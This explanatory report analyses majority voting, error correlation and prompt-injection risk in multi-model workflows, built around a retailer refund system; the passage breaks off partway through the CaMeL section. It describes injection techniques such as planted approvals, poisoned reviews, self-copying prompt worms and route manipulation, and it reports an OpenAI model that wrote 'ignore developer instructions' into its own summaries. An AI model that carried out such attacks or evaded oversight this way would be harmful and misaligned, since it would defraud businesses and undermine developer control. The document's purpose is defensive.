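The 0.9% figure holds only if the calls err independently. If something in the e-mail leads all five calls to the same conclusion in 30% of cases, five votes are no more accurate than one in those cases. The majority is then wrong 0.7 × 0.86% + 0.3 × 10% of the time, or about 3.6%. Adding more votes could not bring the rate below 3%.

Error correlation, written ρ, measures how much more often two calls are wrong together than independent calls would be:

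```
ρ = [P(both wrong) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]
```

Here ρ is 0.3. Any two calls are both wrong in 3.7% of cases, not in the 1% that independence would give.

Correlation makes the result of a vote less steady. The share of wrong votes among N independent calls has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. If every pair of calls has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large, the same as for a smaller number of independent calls:

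```
effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)
```

Nitarach (2026) calculates in *Model Capability Dominates* that eight votes with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 count as about 2.6 independent votes. However many votes are added, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who count as about ten.

But the number of effective votes measures only how much the vote share varies, and two systems with the same ρ can have very different error rates. With many votes, the error rate approaches the floor that Anchan and Sen describe, which depends on how often a single call is more likely to be wrong than right. The table compares the shared-outcome example with another system where ρ is also 0.3. In that system, calls are never wrong on 73% of e-mails, and on the other 27% each call has an independent 37% chance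 of error.

| Votes | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, shared outcome in 30% of cases | Majority wrong, 27% of e-mails hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| 101 | almost never | 3.0% | 0.1% |

The system with hard e-mails does worse with five votes. With 101 votes it does far better, because the right answer is still the more likely one on every e-mail. The developer can find out which of the two systems is closer to the real one by running the real one repeatedly on old e-mails.

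### What panels of real models do

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905.

The vote corrected many errors. The 15 models averaged 0.746, so the panel beat a typical member by almost ten points. It lost to the best model partly because even models that scored below 0.6 had an equal vote. A few of the hardest questions were also unfair, for instance because they depended on a document the models didn't receive.

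On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group as a whole has the knowledge but that voting can't extract it. The figure is weak evidence for this, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, which is too low for a developer to treat unanimity as near-certainty. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the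 "errors" may be defensible readings.

Asking one model repeatedly usually corrects fewer errors than asking different models. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 models on tasks such as fact checking and code review. Repeated samples from one model made nearly identical errors, and a majority vote of three barely improved on a single vote. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates from one small model typically counted as about 1.1 independent ones, while 30 from different models counted as about 1.65.

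Evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies reduces shared errors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, found that models of the same family shared more errors on medical questions than models of different families. Li and Hai found no clear family effect after adjusting for ability, and in the Colombian test the strongest models gave similar answers regardless of who made them. The gains are modest in any case. When Turkmen and colleagues chose models that complement each other, their best panel of five was wrong on 16.3% of the medical questions, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models.

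Another remedy is to give each model family a single vote. Bugaud (2026, *Hidden Clones*) tested this with 17 models that answer questions about images and together count as about 2.9 independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions in the main test, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. One vote per family raised the panel's accuracy on those questions from zero to 26%, but lowered it by 1.5 points on easy questions. Those are much more common, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. A version that also gave accurate families more weight raised overall accuracy by about half a point.

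### Different prompts for the same question

A cheaper option is to use one model with several prompts, so that the calls approach the problem differently. Nitarach tested this in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system ran gpt-oss-120b eight times on each problem and took a vote. With the same prompt for all eight calls, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Nitarach then changed some of the prompts to instruct the model to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to identify the type of problem before solving it. Three such mixtures solved 40, 40 and 38 problems.

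Each mixture ran only once, and the baseline ranged from 34 to 42, so the test could have missed a small gain, though a large one is unlikely. The alternative prompts were also somewhat weaker by themselves, with scores of 36 to 39, which may have offset any benefit from variety.

Nitarach argues that random sampling had already made the errors independent, and reports a negative error correlation for all 19 problems where it could be calculated. The correlations don't support this claim, because estimating accuracy and correlation from the same votes on a single problem always gives a correlation of −1/(N − 1), whatever the model does. The calculation also excludes problems where every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, and shared errors would be most obvious in the second group.

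Voting with a single prompt did help, however. One attempt was right 69% of the time, or on about 34.5 problems, nearly five fewer than the vote solved. This is likely because the answers were numbers, so wrong attempts could scatter over many values and the right answer could win with less than half of the votes. Voting works less well for yes-or-no checks, such as the retailer's payment checks, because every mistaken call votes for the same wrong answer.

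Majority voting also discards some right answers. At least one of 20 attempts was right on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, so a better way of choosing among the attempts could have solved more. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes judging the reasoning behind the answers, so that a well-supported minority can win. But a model that judges the reasoning also makes errors. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines cases where the aggregator failed even though a right answer was available. In 13 of 19 such cases on a set of very hard exam questions, the aggregator had found the decisive evidence but misread or ignored it.

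### A million steps without an error

Voting worked far better in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The system solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Every move was a separate step, and each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, received the strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

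The system took at least three votes on each step and kept sampling until one answer led every other by three. If a call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, a required lead of k votes gives:

```
P(right answer wins) = p^k / [p^k + (1 − p)^k]
```

If one call in 1,000 is wrong, a chain without voting has practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. Requiring the winning answer at each step to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step. The rule also saves calls, because it adds votes only where the first ones disagree.

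Before counting a vote, the system discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and sampled a new one. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate. But discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong, which are the errors that voting can fail to correct. One step still needed 18 rounds.

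Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The strategy is known in advance, so no call has to plan. The position of the discs contains everything the next call needs, which avoids the information loss that harms other chains. Each position has one right move under the strategy, so code can compare answers character by character. Most importantly, the steps are similar, and none turned out to be one the model usually gets wrong. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none where both runs failed.

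The vote that failed on the larger Checkers Jumping puzzles of Pushkin and Abbé also required a lead of three, and the formula explains the failure. If a call is right only 40% of the time on some move, more voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A lead of three lowers the chance of the right answer to 23%, and a lead of ten lowers it to 2%.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve Tower of Hanoi, and they chose it only to test whether models can carry out long procedures. The retailer could use their method to extract order numbers, since two order numbers either match or don't. The method would be harder to use for summaries of complaints, because something would first have to decide whether two differently worded summaries mean the same thing.

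### Any objection or most objections

For the payment checks, the retailer also has to decide how many objections should stop a refund. Suppose that each of three checks objects to 5% of good refunds, and to 80% of bad ones if it can detect the fault at all. If the checks' errors are independent, the aggregator's rule has a large effect on how many good refunds are stopped and how many bad ones get through. In the last column, only one check can detect the fault, and the other two object by accident 5% of the time.

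| A refund is held if | Good refunds held | Bad refunds paid, all checks can detect the fault | Bad refunds paid, only one check can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any check objects | 14.3% | 0.8% | 18.1% |
| At least two object | 0.7% | 10.4% | 92.2% |
| All three object | 0.01% | 48.8% | 99.8% |

The last column describes the retailer's actual design. A dishonest claim can be polite and within the policy, so only the fraud check can be expected to flag it. A majority rule would overrule that check and pay 92% of such claims. When checks look for different faults, each one should therefore be able to stop the payment, as in the retailer's code. Majority voting should be used within a single check, such as the policy check.

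If all three calls answer the same question, the number of objections required to hold a refund should depend on the cost of a hold and the cost of a bad payment. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 refunds are bad, and each held refund takes five euros' worth of staff time. Requiring one objection instead of two holds about 1,350 more refunds, which costs about 6,700 euros, and prevents 19 bad payments. That is worthwhile if a bad payment costs more than about 350 euros. The retailer could require two objections for a kettle and only one for a refund of 900 euros.

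Shared errors weaken the stricter rule most. If the three calls share one outcome in 30% of cases, stopping at any objection lets through 6.6% of bad refunds, eight times as many as with independent errors. Under the two-objection rule, the share rises only from 10.4% to 13.3%. The stricter rule still misses fewer bad refunds, but a developer who assumed independent errors would badly overestimate its safety.

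In Li and Hai's test of 28 models, setting the threshold according to how serious each of the two mistakes is, while assuming independent errors, reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a majority vote. Also accounting for the measured correlations increased the reduction to 16%. Most of the benefit therefore came from weighing the two mistakes, which doesn't require knowing how the errors overlap.

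No threshold can make up for checks that rarely flag errors. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on students' programs, and most of them recognised less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of it. Rejecting feedback once four models objected raised this to 30.9% while still passing 95.5% of valid feedback, but more than two thirds of the invalid feedback still got through. These models are now old, and finding the best threshold required examples that people had already labelled.

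Checks can also share errors because of what the workflow puts in their contexts. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six small open-weight models whether texts were unsafe. When the models judged alone, their majority wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless texts, compared with the 8.6% expected if their errors were independent. Hu and Qu then showed all six models the same invented comments, in which six peers gave the wrong verdict. With these comments, the majority flagged every harmless text, including a question about how to gut a fish.

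The models followed about 75% of the comments that called a text unsafe but only 17% of those that called it safe, so the share of harmful texts the panel missed hardly changed. Hu and Qu also tried commercial models, which varied widely in their responses. For the retailer, the safest arrangement is to have every check finish before any check can read another's verdict in the case file.

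## How do injected instructions enter a workflow and spread?

Hu and Qu planted the false comments in their test, but in the retailer's system any outsider can plant text by sending an e-mail. For example, the customer with the broken kettle, who paid 40 euros for it, could falsely add that a supervisor has already approved a refund of 900 euros. The order is real and belongs to the sender, so the router and the gate would handle the e-mail correctly and pass it on.

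*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of injection attacks, distinguishes attempts to change which actions a system takes from attempts to change only the content of those actions, such as the amount of a payment. In a workflow, code fixes most of the actions, so an outsider can mostly change only their content. That is enough to steal money, because the refund process can run as designed and still pay 900 euros instead of 40. According to *ARGUS* (2026), outside text has so much influence because requests often leave a decision open, such as which bill to pay, and the system has to make it based on what it reads while carrying out the request.

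### How a summary hides its source

The planted sentence can get through the extraction step in two ways. The model may follow it as an instruction, or it may summarise the complaint as intended and write "arrived broken, refund of 900 euros approved by supervisor". In the second case, no model has followed an outsider's instruction, but the deciding call receives the sentence in a field that the retailer's own software filled in, with no sign that a customer wrote it. If the summary had included "customer says", the deciding call could have treated the approval as a claim to check.

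*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that only markers in the input separate the developer's instructions from outside text, so even the first call has little basis for telling them apart. After the extraction step, the customer's words no longer have those markers.

Multiplying the rates at which each call follows injections can underestimate the risk of a chain, because the second call receives the text in a form that looks more trustworthy and may follow it much more often. For two calls that each follow 3% of injections when tested separately, multiplying gives a success rate of only about one attack in 1,100. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a 31% success rate for injections that travel in messages between agents. In some of these attacks, a compromised agent puts instructions in its output. In others, it writes so much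 that the next agent's own instructions drop out of the context.

Free-text summaries are particularly easy to manipulate. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested models that help security staff read computer logs, which can contain text from attackers. With one technique, which imitated the structure of the log, 96% of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Almost none explicitly called the log harmless, so a gate that checked for that verdict would have missed nearly all the successful attacks. Restricting the model's output reduced the success rate to 38%. Some attacks still worked because the manipulated model could pick a reassuring template. Classification was harder to manipulate, since a label gives the model no choice about what to leave out.

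Summaries can carry instructions even when nobody attacks the system. According to Xakep's *OpenAI раскрыла еще шесть случаев проблемного поведения своих моделей* (2026), OpenAI found that an unreleased model had written instructions into 27 automatic summaries of its own conversations. In one, it wrote that later instances should ignore further instructions from the developer. The figure doesn't measure how often later instances followed the instructions.

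### Choosing the branch

The sender of the kettle e-mail doesn't need to manipulate the router, because a refund request goes to the refund branch anyway. But if technical support could send out replacement kettles without a fraud check, a thief would want the router to label the e-mail "fault" instead. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* lists a similar attack, in which injected text sends work that needs compliance checks to a coding agent that has none.

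Planted text can therefore influence which tools become available and which checks the request has to pass, even if it contains no instruction. The attacks on cost routers worked by raising a classifier's score, and an e-mail written in the style of a fault report might be enough to change the route here.

### One more document, one more try

Before paying a large claim, the retailer might check whether other customers have reported the same fault by running 100 model calls in parallel, each on one product review. Anyone can post a review, so an attacker could post all 100. Suppose each planted review has a 1% chance of making its call follow the injected text, and the tries are independent. The formula for a job with several parts then gives the chance of at least one success as about 10% for ten planted reviews (1 − 0.99^10) and about 63% for 100 (1 − 0.99^100).

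*AgentSys* (2026) notes that attackers can seed many web pages or documents in this way without ever dealing with the system directly.

Real attack attempts are not independent of one another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report success rates for repeated attacks on two older Anthropic models. The last column shows the rates that independent attempts would have produced.

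| Model | One try | Repeated tries | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |

If attempts against Opus 4.5 had been independent, the success rate would have reached 63% after 21 attempts, but it took 100. Some test scenarios were probably easy to attack and others nearly impossible, much as a few hard e-mails can account for most of a chain's errors. The chance that at least one of the 100 reviews succeeds is therefore between 1%, if they all succeed or fail together, and 63%, if they are independent. An attacker can raise it toward 63% by making the reviews as different from one another as possible.

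Giving each review its own call still has an advantage over having one agent read them all, because injected text can corrupt only the output of the call that reads it. *AgentSys* explains that injected text stays in a single agent's working memory, where it can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

### From one branch to the final decision

The harm that one output does depends on the aggregator. If code counts how many reviews mention the fault, a hijacked call changes the count by one. If a model summarises the 100 outputs, the hijacked one can outweigh the other 99. Suppose it contains the false claim that the manufacturer has recalled the kettle and promised every buyer a refund. A good summary should include such a rare and important finding, so the planted claim reaches the deciding call.

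*FlowSteer* (2026) traced how injected text spreads in systems where a model plans the workflow. Misleading text in the task request first biased the plan. The agents then acknowledged the false premise, reworded it and passed it on in ordinary messages until it reached the final aggregation. By then several agents had restated the claim, which can look like independent confirmation.

The retailer's payment aggregator is harder to get past because any failed check stops the refund. Suppose all three checks would normally fail on a bad refund, and planted text has a 10% chance of making each one pass. If the outcomes are independent, all three pass 0.1% of the time. If one pass were enough, the attack would succeed 27% of the time. But the fraud check and the tone check read the same e-mail, so text that works on one may well work on the other.

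The false approval may work without suppressing any of the checks. The policy check receives a decision that mentions a supervisor's approval, and the policy may allow supervisors to make exceptions. The fraud check reads the e-mail but has no record of real approvals to compare it with. The tone check finds the message polite. All three checks pass, so code pays the 900 euros.

### Text that stays or copies itself

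Injected text can also take effect long after it is planted. The fraud check reads notes that customers typed into earlier orders, so someone could plant a note with a cheap purchase and make the fraudulent claim months later. *The Devil is in the Context* includes injections meant to change what an agent stores for future tasks, and others written to trigger an action only when a stated condition is met. A conditional injection may do nothing while the developer is testing the system.

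Planted text can leave the system in the reply to the customer. If the reply quotes the text and the recipient's e-mail program has an AI assistant, that assistant receives it too. In 2024, researchers demonstrated prompts that copy themselves, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) credits two early incidents with establishing AI worms as a category of attack.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models were vulnerable to self-replicating prompt injections. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an assistant to answer an e-mail and book a training session. Hidden text in the e-mail caused the assistant to reply in Spanish and include the entire original message, so anything that read the reply would receive the same injection. In another test, the injection spread through a file. Both attacks worked on a version of the small model GPT-5.4-mini and were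 found by a model built in the style of GPT-Red, which OpenAI trains to attack its other models. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found a third attack, which spread through Slack messages and worked on GPT-5.5 itself. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI observed no impact outside simulated tool calls.

### A model of how claims spread

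Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied what happens after a single false claim enters a system of several agents. They count a claim as adopted if an agent's output states or implies it, or if the agent's conclusion would not hold without it. Mentioning the claim to reject it doesn't count. By this definition, a deciding call that grants 900 euros because of the false approval has adopted it, even if the call's output never mentions a supervisor.

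In their model, s_i(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. The average over all agents, S(t), is the coverage. If coverage stays above a chosen level for several rounds, the system has reached a false consensus. From one round to the next:

```
s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t)
           + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − product over sources j of (1 − β × s_j(t))]
```

The first term covers agents that have already adopted the claim. They drop it with probability δ per round, through self-correction, outside evidence or forgetting. The second term covers agents that haven't adopted it. Each source j whose output they read passes the claim on with probability β per round if it has adopted the claim itself. If β = 0.37 and an agent reads four sources that have all adopted the claim, it adopts the claim in a single round with probability 1 − 0.63^4, or about 84%.

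While few agents have adopted the claim, the equation is nearly linear. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 everywhere else. Then:

```
s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] × s(t)

growth factor per round  =  1 − δ + βρ(A)
the claim spreads when      βρ(A) > δ
```

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves s(t) unchanged, and ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. ρ(A) measures how quickly the number of routes through the graph grows as the routes get longer. If five agents all read one another, each further step multiplies the number of routes by four, so ρ(A) = 4. If a central agent exchanges messages with four workers, the number of routes quadruples every two steps, so ρ(A) = 2. In a graph without loops, every route ends, so ρ(A) = 0.

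Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to 20 runs of each layout, each run with five agents and five rounds. The values of ρ(A) follow from the layouts.

| Layout | β | δ | ρ(A) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with a central agent | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Mesh, where all read all | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with a few random backward links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0 to 1.7 | 82% |

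The star and the mesh are far above the threshold. The chain is below it, since 0.92 × 0 is less than 0.005, yet the claim still reached 92% coverage. The threshold concerns whether a small error keeps growing over many rounds. In a one-pass chain, a claim doesn't multiply, but it can survive every handoff. If each of four handoffs preserves it with probability 0.92, it reaches the last step 72% of the time, and with probability 0.99, 96% of the time. The p^N formula applies here too, but a developer who improves the handoffs so that real details survive also helps false ones survive.

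The retailer's workflow also has no loops, so ρ(A) = 0 even though one e-mail goes to several model calls. A workflow with ρ(A) = 0 is therefore not necessarily safe. Adding an evaluator-optimizer loop, in which two calls keep reading each other's output, raises ρ(A) to 1. If β is larger than δ, a false claim can then become more firmly established with every round.

The evidence for the fitted values is weaker than the close fit suggests. The runs tracked a meaningless codeword, so they measured how readily agents copy text rather than how readily they believe a claim. Xie and colleagues also fitted two parameters to only four points per layout. On records of their actual attacks, the model was typically off by about 17 percentage points. They call the threshold a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk, which seems right.

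### One false claim in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then tested six popular frameworks in two ways. In one test, they put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions and measured how many agents adopted it. An outsider couldn't normally write there, so this is close to a worst case. In the other, they inserted a single false message where users, documents and other agents supply text. This attack counted as successful if the false claim affected the final result. The table gives the range over three sets of tasks, with 60 runs per set.

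| Framework | Layout | Final coverage, first test | Attack presented as policy | Attack presented as a security warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89% | 85–97% | 100% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% | 98–100% | 77–97% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% | 95–100% | 98–100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% | 32–52% | 33–47% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 100% | 98–100% |

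Without a cover story, the same false claims almost always failed, except on MetaGPT's mathematics and logic tasks, where they succeeded 46.7% of the time. This fits OpenAI's observation that the most effective real attacks look like ordinary business messages, as the false approval does. Several of the systems included a reviewer, but the reviewers didn't reliably stop the claim.

The layout explains only part of the results. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a central agent, yet CrewAI was much harder to attack from outside. It also mattered where the false claim started. In LangGraph, a claim that started with the central agent spread to the whole system, but only 9.7% of the agents adopted one that started with a worker. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. For a workflow developer, this makes the calls that feed the most other steps the first place to look for untrusted text. In the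 retailer's system, these include the extraction call, whose output goes to the gate, the policy lookup and the decision.

The high success rates cover only what happens once a false message is already circulating, not how often an outsider's text gets that far.

### Tracking where a claim came from

As a defence, Xie and colleagues built a layer between the agents without changing their layout. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed, including where each came from. The layer passes on claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer blocks the message and returns it to the sending agent with the evidence and a request to rewrite it.

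The difficult cases are claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The fastest setting labels them as uncertain, forwards them, and keeps them out of the confirmed record. The balanced setting verifies them only when they come from influential agents, such as those that summarise or make decisions. The strict setting uses a model to help verify all of them against a knowledge base.

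Averaged over three frameworks, these settings kept the false claim out of the final result in 89%, 93% and 94% of runs, and nearly all of those runs produced a usable result. The strict setting used about 58,000 tokens per usable result, compared with 21,000 for the fastest. Asking each agent to review its own message before sending it worked in only 32% of runs. Discarding entire messages does much more damage to the work than removing single claims. A guardrail that judged whole messages kept the claim out in 79% of runs, but only 11% of runs ended with a usable, uncorrupted result.

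Blocking was essential, because when the layer checked claims without blocking them, only 3.1% of runs avoided the false claim, about the same as with no defence. The defence was also weaker in some cases than on average. In LangGraph, the fastest setting stopped only 58.3% of the attacks presented as policy.

The defence needs a source to check claims against. The researchers had built a knowledge base for their tasks, and the retailer would need a record of supervisors' approvals. Without one, the layer could only mark the 900-euro approval as uncertain, and the deciding call might accept it anyway. Xie and colleagues also didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence, for example by planting claims that no available record could contradict.

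### Injected instructions on the public web

Two studies from 2026 searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for injected instructions. Google, which reported its results in April, searched for known phrases, sorted the matches with its Gemini model, and had people review the results. Most early matches were articles about prompt injection. The genuine cases included pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and text meant to keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual website owners. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no totals, so the increase could be from a very small number.

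*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses from the archive, or about one page in 124,000. Website operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites, and users had placed only 1.8%, for example in comments. The most common template in the paper's full collection, which also draws on two other sources, is an instruction to output random numbers. Both studies searched for known wording, so they would have missed injections that read like ordinary business text.

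Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injected instructions. When the models received plain text, they followed up to 8% of the injections, and smaller models were the most vulnerable. When the page's structure was preserved, they followed only 0.2% to 1.1%. So a harmless-looking code step that turns a web page into plain text can make the next model call easier to manipulate.

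Neither study covers e-mail, where the retailer's risk lies. A thief who e-mails the retailer knows that the refund system will read the message and can issue refunds, whereas someone who plants text on a public page has to wait for an AI system to read it.

### Success rates against current models

AI companies publish success rates for attacks on their models, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 2.94% to 3.77% of indirect attacks, which arrive in e-mails, files or tool outputs, succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Direct attacks by the user on the Sol version succeeded about 0.05% of the time. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites a blog's analysis of OpenAI's figures, which implies that 2.87% of indirect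 attacks succeeded. A workflow that processes outsiders' text mainly faces indirect attacks, so the low success rate of direct attacks is weak evidence that it is safe.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for its July model, Claude Opus 5. A single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time, and attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. On the same test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time.

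Some current models are far easier to attack than others. The security company Gray Swan launched an independent tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a workflow uses a cheap open-weight model to extract information from e-mail and a strong closed model to make decisions, the weaker model may be the one exposed to injected instructions in the e-mail.

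The software around a model can affect how often attacks succeed as much as the model does. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 browser agents in 129 test scenarios. These figures apply to Anthropic's own software, and a retailer that calls the model from its own code may not get the same protection.

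The test closest to the refund system involved an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then attacked the live system. It cut the price of one product to 50 cents, listed an expensive new one at the same price and cancelled another customer's order. The retailer's software can take the same kinds of action, although few thieves have a tool as capable as GPT-Red.

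Low success rates are less reassuring when sending a few hundred e-mails costs almost nothing. If a thief's e-mails worked as well as the test attacks, a 2.87% success rate would mean an average of one success for about every 35 e-mails, and a 0.2% rate would mean one for about every 500. These averages hold even if the attempts are not independent.

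## Which workflow designs keep untrusted text away from actions?

A persistent thief will probably find an e-mail that works, so the retailer needs a design that limits the damage from a successful injection. Filters that look for suspicious text can't guarantee this, because determined testers have repeatedly got past them.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action, such as a payment or the release of private data. The principle also covers outputs that could do harm later, such as by misleading another model. The refund system violates it even though the extraction call has no tools, because the free-text complaint that the call passes on can still contain the false approval.

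Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable safety guarantees. They describe six patterns that each trade some of an agent's abilities for protection. Most are familiar workflow designs with an added restriction.

### Six restricted patterns

An action selector is a router that never returns the results of actions to the model. The model translates a request into one of several predefined actions, such as linking to a customer's last order or opening the password settings. Text stored in the order database can't influence the model, because the model never receives it. The customer's own message can, but only by changing which predefined action the model selects.

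One of the paper's case studies is a chatbot for a furniture retailer. A classifier that accepts only questions about furniture may not keep the chatbot on topic, because it classifies each message as a whole. A customer can get a forbidden request through by attaching it to a question about sofas. An action selector can't carry out that request because none of its predefined actions does so.

In plan-then-execute, a model writes a prompt chain before it reads any untrusted text. If a user asks it to e-mail today's schedule to a manager, the model commits to reading the calendar and then sending a message to the manager's address. A malicious calendar entry can change the text of the message, but it can't add a step or change the address. Even a fixed list of harmless tools isn't always safe. If the plan only finds and moves files, injected text might still get a confidential file moved to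 a public drive. Code-then-execute replaces the list of steps with a program, which can branch and call other models.

Map-reduce restricts what parallel calls can return. Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. The system reads each file in a separate call that has no tools and can return only yes or no, then collects the files marked yes. A malicious file can be wrongly marked as an invoice, but it can't change the answer for any other file.

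The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023, separates planning from reading. Much like an orchestrator, a privileged model receives the user's request, assigns work and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. Its output goes into a variable that the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing its contents. Ordinary code fills in the value when a tool runs.

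Context minimization is a prompt chain that drops text once a step has used it. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to grant a huge discount. The first call turns the message into a database query. The call that writes the answer receives the query and its results, but not the message.

| Pattern | Workflow shape | What injected text can still do | What the system gives up |
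|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Router | Select another listed action | Requests that nobody foresaw |
| Plan-then-execute | Chain | Change the values that planned tools receive | Choosing steps in response to what it reads |
| Map-reduce | Parallel calls | Change the result for its own document | Tasks that require reading documents together |
| Dual model | Orchestrator and workers | Change the contents of variables | Planning around what the text says |
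| Code-then-execute | Chain with branches and loops | Change values and select planned branches | Cases that the program doesn't cover |
| Context minimization | Chain | Influence the step that reads it | Details of the request in later steps |

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is a system from Google DeepMind that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It combines code-then-execute with the dual-model pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a plan for telling Bob about a meeting, which looks roughly like this:

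```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = quarantined_model("Find Bob's e-mail address.", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The system works in five steps:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and calls the tools. The privileged model doesn't receive the results.
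3. Where the plan needs information from a text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has to return a value of a stated type, here an e-mail address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Values computed from other values keep track of those sources.
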